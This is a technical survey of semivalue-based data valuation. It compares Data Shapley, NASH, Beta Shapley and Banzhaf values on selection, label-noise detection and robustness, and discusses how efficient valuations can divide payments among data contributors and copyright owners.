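When each point has a fixed weight wᵢ and a set's utility is a function f of its total weight that never decreases, replacing a point with one of higher weight can never lower the utility. The best set of any size therefore consists of the points with the highest weights, and the Shapley value ranks the points in the same order. A weighted majority game is an example, with votes as the weights and f jumping from 0 to 1 at the quota. Every regular semivalue would select equally well in this case, so efficiency brings no advantage.

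The function f can flatten out, which allows diminishing returns, but one point cannot be better than another in one coalition and worse in a different one. The three-point game breaks this rule because point 1 scores 30 and point 2 scores 20 when each is alone, but point 1 scores 32 and point 2 scores 40 when each is paired with point 3.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Data Shapley was good at avoiding bad points but much less useful for choosing among good ones. The team trained logistic regression models on sets of 200 points and compared top-m selection with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the Data Shapley selections were slightly better or worse than the average random subset and much worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, they came close to the best random subset or beat it.

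Wang and colleagues suggest a way to predict whether top-m selection will work. Estimating Shapley values already produces the utilities of thousands of subsets, and an engineer can fit a function of the form above to them. In their experiments, a close fit went with good selections, but the quality of selections varied widely when the fit was poor. They advise using the test to compare versions of similar data, since its results may not be comparable across different kinds of data.

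Chi and colleagues give a guarantee based on how strongly returns diminish. They assume that adding data never lowers utility and that a point never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. For each point, divide what it adds to all the others by what it achieves alone. The curvature c is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios, so c = 0 means that returns do not diminish at all. If Sₘ is the top-m selection of any semivalue and S* is the best set of that size, then

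$$U(S_m)\ge(1-c)^2\,U(S^*)$$

The proof starts from the fact that every marginal contribution of point i, and so every semivalue of i, lies between (1 − c)U(i) and U(i). The utility of Sₘ is therefore at least (1 − c) times the sum of its points' values. That sum is at least as large as the sum for S*, which is at least (1 − c)U(S*). The proof does not use the total of all the values.

The guarantee is often weak. In the previous section's four-point game with diminishing returns, point 3 has a utility of 20 alone but adds only 2 to the other three points, so c is 0.9. The formula guarantees only 1% of the best possible utility, even though the two points with the highest Shapley values are a best pair. If any point adds nothing to the full dataset, c equals 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Chi and colleagues recommend the result mainly for explaining failures.

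### Separate values for each validation example

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a method called NASH, which keeps a separate value for each validation example. The paper first defines when Shapley values contain enough information for selection. A utility function is (ε, δ)-Shapley-informative at size m if there is a function f such that, for a random set M of m points,

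$$\Pr\Bigl[\bigl|U(M)-f\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i\bigr)\bigr|\le\varepsilon\Bigr]\ge 1-\delta$$

In other words, the sum of a set's values is usually enough to work out its utility to within ε.

Overall accuracy often fails this test, because two training points can have the same value but help with different validation examples. In one dataset, the researchers found two points with equal Shapley values for overall accuracy, but the correlation between the points' values across individual validation examples was only 0.176.

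The utility for a single validation example is simpler because it is always 1 or 0. The paper assumes that each training point either never makes this prediction wrong or never corrects it. Under that assumption, a threshold on the sum of the values separates correct predictions from wrong ones with a bounded chance of error. The assumption failed in less than 0.2% of the marginal contributions sampled for any training point. This low rate supports the assumption, although a point that seldom changes a prediction has few chances to violate it.

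By linearity, averaging these separate values over the validation examples just gives the ordinary Shapley values and the same top-m selection. NASH instead chooses the set M that maximises

$$\sum_{v}-\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(U_v)\Bigr)$$

where U_v is the utility for validation example v and λ is a number that the user tunes. The exponential gives less and less credit for extra support on an example that already has plenty. NASH builds the set one point at a time, always adding the point that raises this total the most.

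In the second case of the three-organisation example, organisations 1 and 2 each have values of ½, ½ and 0 for parts A, B and C, and organisation 3 has 0, 0 and 1. With λ = 1 and one term for each part, NASH first chooses organisation 1 or 2. Adding the other would bring the total to −1.74, but adding organisation 3 brings it to −1.58, so NASH chooses organisation 3, and the resulting pair gives 100% accuracy. Ordinary Data Shapley cannot distinguish between the three organisations.

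The researchers tested NASH with logistic regression on three datasets of 200 training points each. They also fine-tuned two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, with up to 8,530 training examples to choose from. In these main comparisons, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. When the researchers added wrong labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, but NASH still did better. Once the values had been computed, the extra step of choosing 10,000 of 20,000 points with 5,000 validation examples took only about 53 seconds.

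These comparisons measure accuracy on validation data, which NASH is designed to improve, so the gains on new data could be smaller. Adding one point at a time is also not guaranteed in general to come close to the best possible total. The standard guarantee of about 63% of the maximum gain requires that none of the separate values be negative.

NASH uses the sizes of the values as well as their order, but they do not have to add up to the model's utility. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling λ, which the user tunes anyway. The method also improved selections based on the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley. Among the semivalues tested with NASH, the Shapley value performed best overall, while those that gave more weight to small coalitions tended to do well when the selected set was small.

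## Other weights: Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value

Without efficiency, a semivalue can spread its weight over the coalition sizes in many ways. Kwon and Zou used this freedom to make data values less noisy, as did Wang and Jia, but the two pairs addressed different kinds of noise and chose different weights. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley usually favours small coalitions. Wang and Jia used the Banzhaf value, which, for a large dataset, puts nearly all its weight on coalitions that contain about half the data.

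### Noise in large coalitions

As a training set grows, each added example changes the model less. Kwon and Zou argue that a point's average contribution to large coalitions therefore depends mostly on which other points happen to be in the dataset. They treat the other points as random draws from a population and compare the expected size of the average contribution (the signal) with its standard deviation (the noise).

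Their Theorem 1 gives the variance of this average. If j is the size of the coalition after the point has joined, then for a large dataset of n points

$$\operatorname{Var}\approx\frac{j^2\zeta_1}{n}$$

where ζ₁ measures how much any single one of the other points affects the contribution. The theorem requires j to grow more slowly than √n. For 200 points, √n is about 14, so the result offers little guidance on coalitions of 100 or 150. It also requires a certain ratio of variances to stay bounded. Kwon and Zou could not prove this, but the ratio fell with coalition size in their simulations.

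Noise need not grow with j, because ζ₁ in the formula also depends on j and usually shrinks as j grows. Suppose the data points are numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the model estimates the mean by averaging them, and utility is minus the squared error. The expected contribution of a point z, which is the signal, is then about (2σ² − z²)/j², while the noise is about 2σ|z|/(j√n). Both fall as the coalition grows, but the signal falls faster, so the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks like 1/j. In simulations with 500 points, Kwon and Zou found that the ratio generally declined for regression and classification.

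Their finding that mislabelled points stand out in small coalitions but not in large ones comes from tests with 200 training points, 10% of which had flipped labels. In coalitions of more than about 150 points, which receive a quarter of the Shapley value's weight, the 95% confidence bands for correctly labelled and mislabelled points overlapped on all four datasets in their main comparison.

### The Beta Shapley weights

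Beta Shapley lets each of the other points join the coalition with probability t, and draws t from a Beta distribution. Kwon and Zou chose this distribution because it gives the weights a closed form, whereas other distributions can require an integral for each weight. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* states the size weights in an equivalent form to this one:

$$q(s)=\binom{n-1}{s}\frac{B(s+\beta,\;n-1-s+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

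Here B is the beta function, and the average of t is β/(α+β). Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. Raising α shifts weight to small coalitions, while raising β shifts it to large ones and approaches the leave-one-out value. The three-point game shows both effects.

| | Size weights (joining 0, 1, 2 points) | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 25.2 | 18.8 | 10 | 54 |
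| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 42 |
| Beta(1,4) | 1/15, 4/15, 2/3 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 28.8 |

The Beta(4,1) values add up to 12 more than the full model's accuracy. Point 1's lead over point 2 grows from 1 to 6.4, because point 1 contributes most when few other points are present. Beta(1,4) ranks point 2 first.

With more data, the weight can shift much further toward small coalitions. For 200 points, Beta(16,1) gives just over half of its weight to coalitions of eight points or fewer, while the Shapley value gives those sizes 4.5%.

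Kwon and Zou also prove that, for certain statistical estimators trained on a random subsample, drawing points with probabilities proportional to the size of their Beta Shapley values leads to the smallest possible variance as the dataset grows. This is not a reason to prefer Beta(16,1), because the theorem also covers the ordinary Shapley value and doesn't establish which weights reach that minimum fastest.

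### How well Beta Shapley performs

Kwon and Zou compared different weights on 15 datasets, again with 200 training points and 10% of the labels flipped. The model was a logistic regression, which gives the same result every time it is trained on the same data. To detect wrong labels, they divided the values into two clusters and flagged every point whose value was at or below the average of the lower cluster. This rule depends on the spacing between values as well as their order, but doubling all the values would not change which points are flagged.

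They measured detection with the F1 score, where higher is better. In a second test, they trained models on 50 of the 200 points, choosing points with higher values more often.

| Values used | Average F1 for wrong labels | Average accuracy with 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 75.7% |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 75.7% |
| Contributions to single points only | 0.442 | 75.0% |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 74.9% |
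| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 61.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 56.4% |
| Random choice | – | 72.2% |

Favouring large coalitions made results much worse in both tests. The gain from favouring small ones was smaller, especially for choosing training data, where Beta Shapley improved on the Shapley value by less than one percentage point. Using only contributions to single points was worse than Beta(16,1), partly because training often fails with so little data. When the researchers deleted points from the full dataset, starting with the lowest-valued, the Shapley value did slightly better than Beta Shapley. They attribute this to the Shapley value's greater weight on large coalitions, which matter more when most of the data is still present.

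Beta(16,1) also found real labelling errors in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. On the three pairs of classes with the most errors, all of them trees, its F1 score was 0.307, compared with 0.273 for a specialised method for finding label errors.

TransferLab, the group behind the data valuation library pyDVL, reviewed the paper by Kwon and Zou and called the improvement slight. The reviewers expect contributions to very small coalitions to vary a great deal, which the paper does not discuss. They also found that the published code skips the smallest coalition sizes, which the weight formula includes, so the reported results may come from a somewhat different semivalue.

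### Rankings that change from run to run

The noise that concerned Wang and Jia arises even when the dataset stays fixed. Neural networks usually start from random settings and process the training data in random order, so training twice on the same coalition gives two different accuracies. In most marginal contributions, this difference can easily exceed the effect of a single data point.

To measure the problem, Wang and Jia used 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection of photographs, and flipped 10% of the labels. They drew 50,000 coalitions for each valuation method and trained five networks on each coalition, which gave five sets of values. For 20 of the images, five of them mislabelled, they calculated the rank correlation between the sets. A correlation of 1 means that two sets rank the images in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

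| | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

The rankings by Shapley and leave-one-out value were almost entirely due to chance. Under either method, fewer than 10% of the images ranked in the best or worst tenth were in the same tenth in all five runs.

Part of the gap comes from the way Wang and Jia estimated the values. A random arrival order of 2,000 images uses about 2,000 coalitions, so 50,000 coalitions cover only about 25 orders. Each Shapley value is then an average of some 25 noisy differences, while the Banzhaf estimator uses all 50,000 coalitions for every image. All five runs also used the same coalitions, so any error caused by that choice repeats in every run, which makes the values look more stable than they are.

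Wang and Jia also ran a smaller test with ten artificial data points, where they could calculate all the values exactly and add random noise to the utilities. *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) cites this test as confirmation that the Banzhaf ranking is the most stable under such noise.

The direct way to reduce noise from random training is to train several models on each coalition and average their scores. Wang and Jia define utility as the expected performance over all the randomness in training, but estimating it well multiplies the computation required. They therefore looked for the semivalue whose ranking is most robust to noise in the utilities.

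### The safety margin

Noise can easily reverse the order of two points that are almost equally good, so Wang and Jia consider only pairs with a clear difference. As in the group-testing method, let Dᵢⱼ(s) be the average of U(S with i) − U(S with j) over all coalitions S of s other points. Points i and j are τ-distinguishable if Dᵢⱼ(s) is at least τ at every size s.

In the three-point game, point 2 beats point 3 by 10 when each is alone and by 4 when each is paired with point 1, so the two are 4-distinguishable. Point 1 beats point 2 by 10 when each is alone but loses by 8 when each is paired with point 3. This pair is not distinguishable for any positive τ, so the theory that follows does not cover it.

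The safety margin of a semivalue is the smallest total distortion of the utilities that can reverse or tie the order of some τ-distinguishable pair in some game. The size of the distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions. With p(s) again standing for the weight on each coalition of size s, Wang and Jia's formula simplifies to

$$\text{Safety margin}=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{s}\,[p(s)+p(s+1)]^2}}$$

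The sum has one squared term for each of the 2ⁿ⁻² coalitions that contain neither i nor j. Before squaring, these terms always add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The Banzhaf value makes them equal because it gives every coalition the same weight. It therefore has the largest safety margin of any semivalue, τ·2^(n/2 − 1).

| Number of data points | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
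|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | τ | 1.4τ | 1.4τ |
| 10 | τ | 5.8τ | 16τ |
| 20 | τ | 13τ | 512τ |

All these margins are too large by a factor of √2, because the published proof counts only one of the two coalitions in each comparison. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so correcting it does not change which one has the largest margin.

Leave-one-out shows the reason for the differences most clearly. If point i leads point j by τ, noise can produce a tie by changing just two utilities by τ/2 each, those of the full dataset without i and without j. For the Banzhaf value, the smallest distortion that produces a tie changes the utility of every coalition that contains exactly one of the two points, which is half of all coalitions. The Shapley value is in between. It puts a lot of weight on each of the smallest and largest coalitions, so large errors in those few can reverse the order.

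Other semivalues also have the largest margin if p(s) + p(s+1) is the same at every coalition size s. Their weights alternate between two values, one for odd sizes and one for even, and they always give the same ranking as the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia see no natural reason to treat odd and even coalitions differently, so they consider the Banzhaf value the only reasonable choice.

### Worst-case noise and training noise

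The safety margin assumes the most damaging noise possible, but the randomness in training is not designed to reverse a ranking. Wang and Jia acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong when the source of the noise is known, but defend it because realistic noise is hard to model. Even for a linear regression with one input and a random starting point, they found the distribution of the error too complicated to analyse further. A realistic model would also need a separate noise distribution for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. Noise can also have causes that nobody can describe in advance, such as faulty hardware or deliberate attacks.

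The margins also look larger than they are, because the total distortion grows with the number of coalitions. With 20 points there are about a million coalitions, so the Banzhaf value's margin of 512τ corresponds to a typical error of only τ/2 in each utility. The equivalent for the Shapley value is about τ/80, so the Banzhaf value still has a large advantage.

The Banzhaf value keeps some of that advantage outside the worst case. If the utilities have independent random errors with the same standard deviation, the error in the difference between two values depends on the same sum of squares, so the Banzhaf value again has the least noise. But a ranking also depends on the size of the difference itself. The next table therefore divides the difference between two points' values by the noise in that difference, assuming four data points and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

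| Gap between the points alongside 0, 1 and 2 others | Beta(4,1) | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The Banzhaf value is best when the gap is the same at every coalition size, the case that determines the safety margin. When the gap is largest in small coalitions, as Kwon and Zou found for mislabelled data, Beta(4,1) is best and the Banzhaf value comes last. The two arguments are compatible because the case for Beta Shapley concerns where the signal is strongest, while the case for the Banzhaf value concerns how errors accumulate.

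In practice, the two rules put most of their weight on almost entirely different coalitions. With 200 points, coalitions of 86 to 113 other points get about 95% of the Banzhaf weight but only about 0.02% of the Beta(16,1) weight. In the first four-point game, the Shapley value ranks point 1 first and the Banzhaf value ranks point 2 first. Beta(4,1) gives point 1 a value of 13.3 and point 2 a value of 10.4. Dropping efficiency can therefore either strengthen the Shapley order or reverse it.

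### Using every model for every point

The Banzhaf value has another practical advantage, which is that a single set of trained models can supply the values of all the data points. Wang and Jia call their method maximum sample reuse. It draws random coalitions by tossing a fair coin for each data point, trains a model on each coalition, and estimates point i's value as

average utility of the coalitions with i − average utility of the coalitions without i

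In the three-point game, the four coalitions that contain point 1 have an average utility of 35, and the other four average 17.5. Point 1's Banzhaf value is the difference, 17.5.

The simpler method trains two models, one with i and one without, and uses the result only for i. To estimate every value to within ε with high probability, it needs on the order of (n log n)/ε² models. Maximum sample reuse needs on the order of (log n)/ε², which is a thousand times fewer for a thousand points. Wang and Jia also prove that no way of drawing coalitions makes this difference of averages work for the Shapley value.

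### Results for the Banzhaf value

Wang and Jia tested the Banzhaf value on 13 datasets with neural networks. In one test, they rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1 and used them as weights in training. The Banzhaf value gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 datasets, though its average lead over the Shapley value was less than one percentage point. The sum of the values does not affect this result, because the rescaling cancels the effect of adding a constant to all the values or multiplying them all by one.

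In the other test, they flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of points with the lowest values. They report that the Banzhaf value did best overall, but their results are mixed. It came first on six of the 13 datasets, the Shapley value and Beta(4,1) on three each, and leave-one-out on one. Averaged over all 13, the Shapley value's F1 was slightly higher, at 0.35 compared with 0.33 for the Banzhaf value.

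Beta Shapley could not run on the four largest datasets because the calculation became numerically unstable. On the other nine, the averages were as follows.

| | Average F1 on nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.44 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.42 |
| Banzhaf | 0.39 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.38 |

Beta(16,1), the best method in Kwon and Zou's detection test, was the worst of these four. The two experiments differ in the model, the flagging rule and the amount of random noise, so it is hard to tell which one changed the result. The Banzhaf value did beat the Shapley value on all four larger datasets, where estimating Shapley values is harder.

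### Weighted Banzhaf values

A weighted Banzhaf value includes each of the other points with a fixed probability w, which is one half for the ordinary Banzhaf value. Setting w to 0 gives each point's value on its own, and setting it to 1 gives the leave-one-out value. In the three-point game, point 1's value minus point 2's is 10 − 18w, so point 1 ranks first if w is below 5/9 and point 2 if it is above.

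Li and Yu found that the ordinary Banzhaf value was often not the most stable member of this family. To explain why, they modelled the noise so that it can grow or shrink with the size of the coalition. Each data point supplies one random factor if it is in the coalition and another if it is not, and the error in the utility is the product of all n factors. If the factors have variances v_in and v_out and covariance c, with c smaller than both variances, the most robust choice is

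$$w^*=\frac{v_{\text{out}}-c}{v_{\text{out}}+v_{\text{in}}-2c}$$

When the two variances are equal, w* is one half, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If larger coalitions have noisier utilities, v_in is greater than v_out, and w* falls below one half, which gives smaller coalitions more weight. For example, v_in = 1.5 and v_out = 0.5 with no covariance give w* = 0.25.

"Most robust" here means that the values have the least uncertainty under the worst noise with these variances and covariance. Li and Yu measure uncertainty by entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is. The criterion measures only how much noise changes the values, not how far apart the values of good and bad points are. Li and Yu acknowledge that the noise model is also a simplification. They could fit it to real training only in tests with ten training and ten validation examples. On two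 such datasets, the formula gave w* of 0.526 and 0.534, close to the ordinary Banzhaf value's 0.5, and those choices produced the most consistent rankings.

In larger experiments, Li and Yu found a much wider range for the most stable w, from 0 to 0.85 across 20 datasets. They flipped 20% of the labels in the datasets, most of which had 1,000 training points, then tried 21 settings of w and repeated each valuation with ten random seeds. The ordinary Banzhaf value was the most stable setting on only one dataset, but it was more stable than the Shapley value on all 20.

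The most stable setting was usually not the best one for finding wrong labels, as four of the datasets show.

| Dataset | Most stable w | Best w for finding wrong labels | F1 at that w | Banzhaf F1 | Shapley F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.229 |
| cpu | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.772 | 0.648 | 0.390 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.609 | 0.346 | 0.412 |
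| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.492 | 0.382 | 0.376 |

A ranking can be stable without being useful. For example, sorting the data by file name would give a correlation of 1 between runs but would find wrong labels only by chance.

On 13 of the 20 datasets, the best setting for finding wrong labels was 0.05, at which a coalition contains about 5% of the data. This supports Kwon and Zou's view that wrong labels are easiest to spot in small coalitions. It also suggests that Beta(16,1) may put too much of its weight on coalitions with only a handful of points.

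The figures favor weighted Banzhaf values in two ways. Li and Yu report the best of the 21 settings for each dataset, but a user would not know the best setting in advance. They also gave each method the same budget of 400,000 utilities. For 1,000 points, that covers about 400 arrival orders for the Shapley value and 200 marginal contributions per point for Beta Shapley. But weighted Banzhaf values can use maximum sample reuse, so all 400,000 utilities help to estimate every point's value.

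### Faster estimates for the other semivalues

Later research has narrowed the Banzhaf value's computational advantage. Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, rank each point using only a weighted sum of the utilities of the coalitions that contain it. They estimate these sums from random coalitions, and they use each trained model to update the score of every point in its coalition.

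Every point's score differs from its true value by the same unknown constant. To find it, Li and Yu add an imaginary data point that has no effect on the model. Its true value must be 0 by the null-player axiom, so subtracting its score from all the others gives their true values. For the Shapley value they can use efficiency instead, because it fixes the sum of the values, which also determines the constant. Efficiency is therefore convenient for this calculation but not necessary.

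For many semivalues, the new method reduces the number of utility evaluations needed for a given overall accuracy from order n² log n to order n log n. The lower order matches the best known guarantee for the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value, the guarantee includes an extra factor of (log n)².

In 2026, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* showed that many of these estimators, including Wang and Jia's, have the same basic error formula. The error depends on how the estimator draws coalitions and on how well a simpler function approximates the utility. The paper's estimator, EASE, uses a first batch of coalitions to improve both. With the same number of utility evaluations, it had a smaller error than existing methods for a range of semivalues. Better estimation may therefore remove some of the instability in the earlier Shapley rankings,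 but the effect of the weights would remain.

### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

For some models, Shapley and Banzhaf values can be compared without estimation error. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* calculates exact values for classifiers that label a test example by a vote among the k closest training examples. When the researchers added randomly labelled points far from the rest of the data, the new points had Banzhaf values of zero and the original points' Banzhaf values did not change. The original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%.

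The reason is again the weight on small coalitions. Suppose k is 5 and a training point has 100 others closer to the test example. It can affect the vote only if fewer than five of those 100 are in the coalition. In a random arrival order, the probability of this is 5/101, or about 5%. If a coin toss decides whether each point is in the coalition, the probability is about 3 in 10²⁴.

This is a good reason to prefer the Banzhaf value when strangers can add worthless data to a shared dataset. The reason is weaker for finding wrong labels, since a mislabelled point far from every test example can also get a value near zero. The paper recommends the Banzhaf value mainly for tasks that use only the ranking.

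### No consistent winner

*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and Zou, 2023) provides a common benchmark for such comparisons, with eleven valuation algorithms, four tasks, a public leaderboard, and datasets of images, text and tables. Other researchers can use it to test new methods under the same conditions, but it is not fully independent, since Zou also helped to develop Data Shapley and Beta Shapley.

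Published comparisons differ on which weights work best. Beta(16,1) performed best in Kwon and Zou's detection test but did worse than the Shapley value in Wang and Jia's. In Li and Yu's tests, the Banzhaf value found more wrong labels than the Shapley value on 18 of 20 datasets, but smaller settings of w usually did even better. Li and Yu conclude that no semivalue is best in every setting and leave open how to identify the right one beforehand.

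Some researchers have kept the Shapley weights and tried to measure the uncertainty instead. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* mentions recent work that derives confidence intervals for Data Shapley under changes in the data distribution. Users could at least see from these intervals when two points' values are too close for their order to mean much.

A developer who wants to find wrong labels can also choose the weights by flipping some labels known to be correct and seeing which semivalue ranks the flipped examples lowest. Random flips may be easier to find than real mistakes, though, because people tend to confuse classes that look alike, such as oaks and maples.

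## Paying data contributors from a total

The case for efficiency is strongest when data values determine payments, because money is limited. Suppose a buyer pays one dollar for each point of accuracy in the three-point game, so the owners of the three data points have 42 dollars to divide. The Shapley values add up to exactly that amount. The Banzhaf values add up to 43.50 dollars, which is 1.50 more than the buyer pays. Leave-one-out values add up to only 18 dollars, leaving 24 with whoever runs the scheme, who then has a reason to prefer rules that pay out less.

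Jia and colleagues call the efficiency axiom group rationality, and the name fits this case well. Owners who know that their data earned 42 dollars have little reason to accept a rule that pays out only 18. In the hospital data market that Jia and colleagues describe, several analysts may pay to use the same medical records for different purposes. Additivity lets the market divide each analyst's payment separately and then add up what each patient is owed. Efficiency ensures that every payment reaches the patients in full.

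With thousands of patients, the shares may be almost equal. Jia and colleagues show that dividing the total equally approximates the Shapley value well if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning no single record changes the model much. They add that stability is hard to prove for complex models such as deep neural networks.

Recent proposals also divide payments this way. Zheng and colleagues, whose market covers services as well as data, describe efficiency as "budget balance", because the broker distributes exactly the utility that the contributions add. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical group of hospitals that sells patient data to a drug company for 1 million dollars and divides the money by Shapley value. The market's operator, who calculates the values, could move 5% of the payout from a small rural hospital to a large client. The payments would still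 add up to 1 million dollars, so checking the total would not reveal the fraud. Privacy rules also prevent the rural hospital from repeating the calculation on everyone's records.

*ZK-VALUE* has each hospital and the buyer publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a dataset without revealing it. The operator then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the values follow from the committed data without seeing the data. Proofs for an ordinary Shapley calculation would take too long, so the paper uses a faster version that sorts similar records into buckets and works from the counts. In tests on 12 datasets, the operator needed seconds to minutes to produce a proof, and checking one took less than 4.6 seconds. The proof confirms that the values were calculated correctly, but not that a hospital's records are original.

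### Scaling other values to fit

Someone who prefers another semivalue can reply that any set of positive scores can be normalised. Multiplying the three Banzhaf values by 42/43.5 works for a single payment, because it gives 16.90, 15.93 and 9.17 dollars, which add up to the 42-dollar pool.

The difficulty appears when the same data earns money in two ways. Suppose a second client pays 30 dollars, but only if the model uses all three points. Each point has a Shapley value of 10 dollars for this second stream. Its Banzhaf value is 7.50 dollars, which normalising raises to 10. The owners can divide the two streams separately or pool all 72 dollars.

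| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, separate or pooled | 27 | 26 | 19 |
| Normalised Banzhaf, separate | 26.90 | 25.93 | 19.17 |
| Normalised Banzhaf, pooled | 27.27 | 26.18 | 18.55 |

Under the normalised Banzhaf value, the owner of point 3 receives 62 cents less when the streams are pooled, and that money goes to the other two owners, even though the data and the clients are the same. Normalised Banzhaf values are not linear, because the scaling factor is 42/43.5 for the first stream, 30/22.5 for the second and 72/66 for the pool. Scaled leave-one-out values are not linear either, and pooling changes them much more. The owner of point 1 receives 14.67 dollars if the streams are separate and 21.33 dollars if they are pooled.

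A contract could require the owners to divide every stream separately. They would still have to agree on what counts as a stream, for example when a customer pays one subscription for two products. The Shapley value avoids this dispute if the utility function measures money.

### Turning utility into revenue

Test scores seldom measure money, but *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market that converts them into money. In its example, shops sell records of how many people walk past, and a logistics company wants to forecast demand for its stock. The company cannot know in advance which shops' records will help, so it bids an amount for each extra point of accuracy rather than for particular datasets.

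The market sets its own price per point before it sees the bid. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the company gets a model trained on the full data. If the bid is lower, the market adds noise to the data, and the company gets a worse model. Writing G(z) for the gain in accuracy that a bid of z would bring, a company that bids b pays

$$r=b\,G(b)-\int_0^b G(z)\,dz$$

Suppose the price is 100 dollars per point, the full data adds 42 points, and bids below the price reduce the gain in proportion. A bid of 100 costs 100 × 42 − 2,100 = 2,100 dollars. A bid of 150 buys the same 42 points for the same amount, because bidding above the price changes neither the model nor the bill. A bid of 50 buys 21 points for 525 dollars. Agarwal and colleagues prove that under this formula a buyer does best by bidding what accuracy is worth to it.

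In this example, half the accuracy brings in only a quarter of the revenue. The shops' Shapley values for accuracy add up to 42 points, not 2,100 dollars, so the market can use them only to set each shop's fraction of the payment. This means the Shapley value has to be normalised too.

The same thing happens in a royalty scheme for generative AI. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose that when a user pays for a generated picture, the artists whose work trained the model should share the money. The players are the copyright owners. For a picture x and a user's prompt Q, the utility of a group S is

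$$U(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x\mid Q)}{p_\emptyset(x\mid Q)}$$

where p_S is the probability that a model trained on the group's work would generate this picture, and p_∅ is the probability for a model trained only on material in the public domain. If an artist's paintings make the picture eight times as likely, they add 3 bits of utility. Each owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of all the Shapley values.

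These shares are not linear in money. Suppose two users each pay one dollar for a picture. For the first picture, artist A has a Shapley value of 8 bits and artist B has 2. For the second, A has 0.5 and B has 1.5. Dividing each dollar separately gives A 80 cents from the first and 25 cents from the second, or 1.05 dollars in total. Adding up the bits first and then dividing the two dollars gives A 1.42 dollars. The Shapley value loses the advantage it had over the normalised Banzhaf value in the two-stream example, because that advantage depended on a utility function that measured money.

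Wang, Deng and colleagues recognise the problem. Nobody knows how much revenue a model trained on only some of the artists' work would have earned, so they use the log-probability as a substitute. They write that efficiency "loses meaning when considering ratios" and suggest that other semivalues might serve as well. A fixed price per unit of utility would restore the link between values and money, but users normally pay per picture, regardless of how much the artists' work contributed to it.

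In their experiments, the shares identified the right source when there was one. The team trained a base model on other artists' paintings, then added works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt in every combination. When the model generated a picture in the style of one of the four, that artist received the largest share. A similar test used logos from four brands, including Starbucks and Google. When the team asked for a Coca-Cola logo, which none of the four had supplied, the shares were nearly equal.

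They count this as a success because no brand received a disproportionate amount. But paying by ratio has a weakness. If all four brands added almost nothing, their Shapley values would be close to zero, yet their shares would still add up to 1 and distribute the whole royalty. It would be more sensible to pay the brands less in total when their work matters less.

*Computational Copyright* (2023) makes a related proposal for AI-generated music, with royalties based on how much each creator's data contributes to a generated piece. Wang, Deng and colleagues group its original attribution method with approximations of leave-one-out values, so the results would need to be scaled before being used to divide a royalty pool.

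### The developer's share

The company that trains the model also expects to be paid. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest treating this developer as one more player, without whom every coalition has a utility of 0. When the players arrive in random order, the developer gets credit for the full utility of the data points that arrived before it. In the three-point game, coalitions of zero, one, two and three data points have average utilities of 0, 20, 36 and 42. The developer is equally likely to arrive after zero, one, two or three points, so its Shapley value is the average of the four utilities, 24.50 dollars out of 42.

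Efficiency does not determine how the three data owners divide the remaining 17.50 dollars, because two methods that each pay out exactly 42 dollars in total split it differently. Their Shapley values in the four-player game are 6.17, 7.17 and 4.17 dollars, which puts point 2 ahead of point 1. The order changes because a data point now earns nothing if it arrives before the developer, so what it adds when no other data is present counts for less. Wang, Deng and colleagues' formula instead subtracts the developer's share and divides the rest in the original proportions. This gives 7.08, 6.67 and 3.75 dollars and keeps point 1 first.

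### Copied data

The most serious objection to efficient payments is that sellers can profit by copying their data. Suppose two sellers hold identical data, and either copy is enough to earn one dollar. Any symmetric and efficient rule pays them 50 cents each. If one seller lists a second copy under a false name, the rule pays about 33 cents for each of the three identical datasets. The copier's income rises from 50 cents to about 67, although the extra copy doesn't improve the model.

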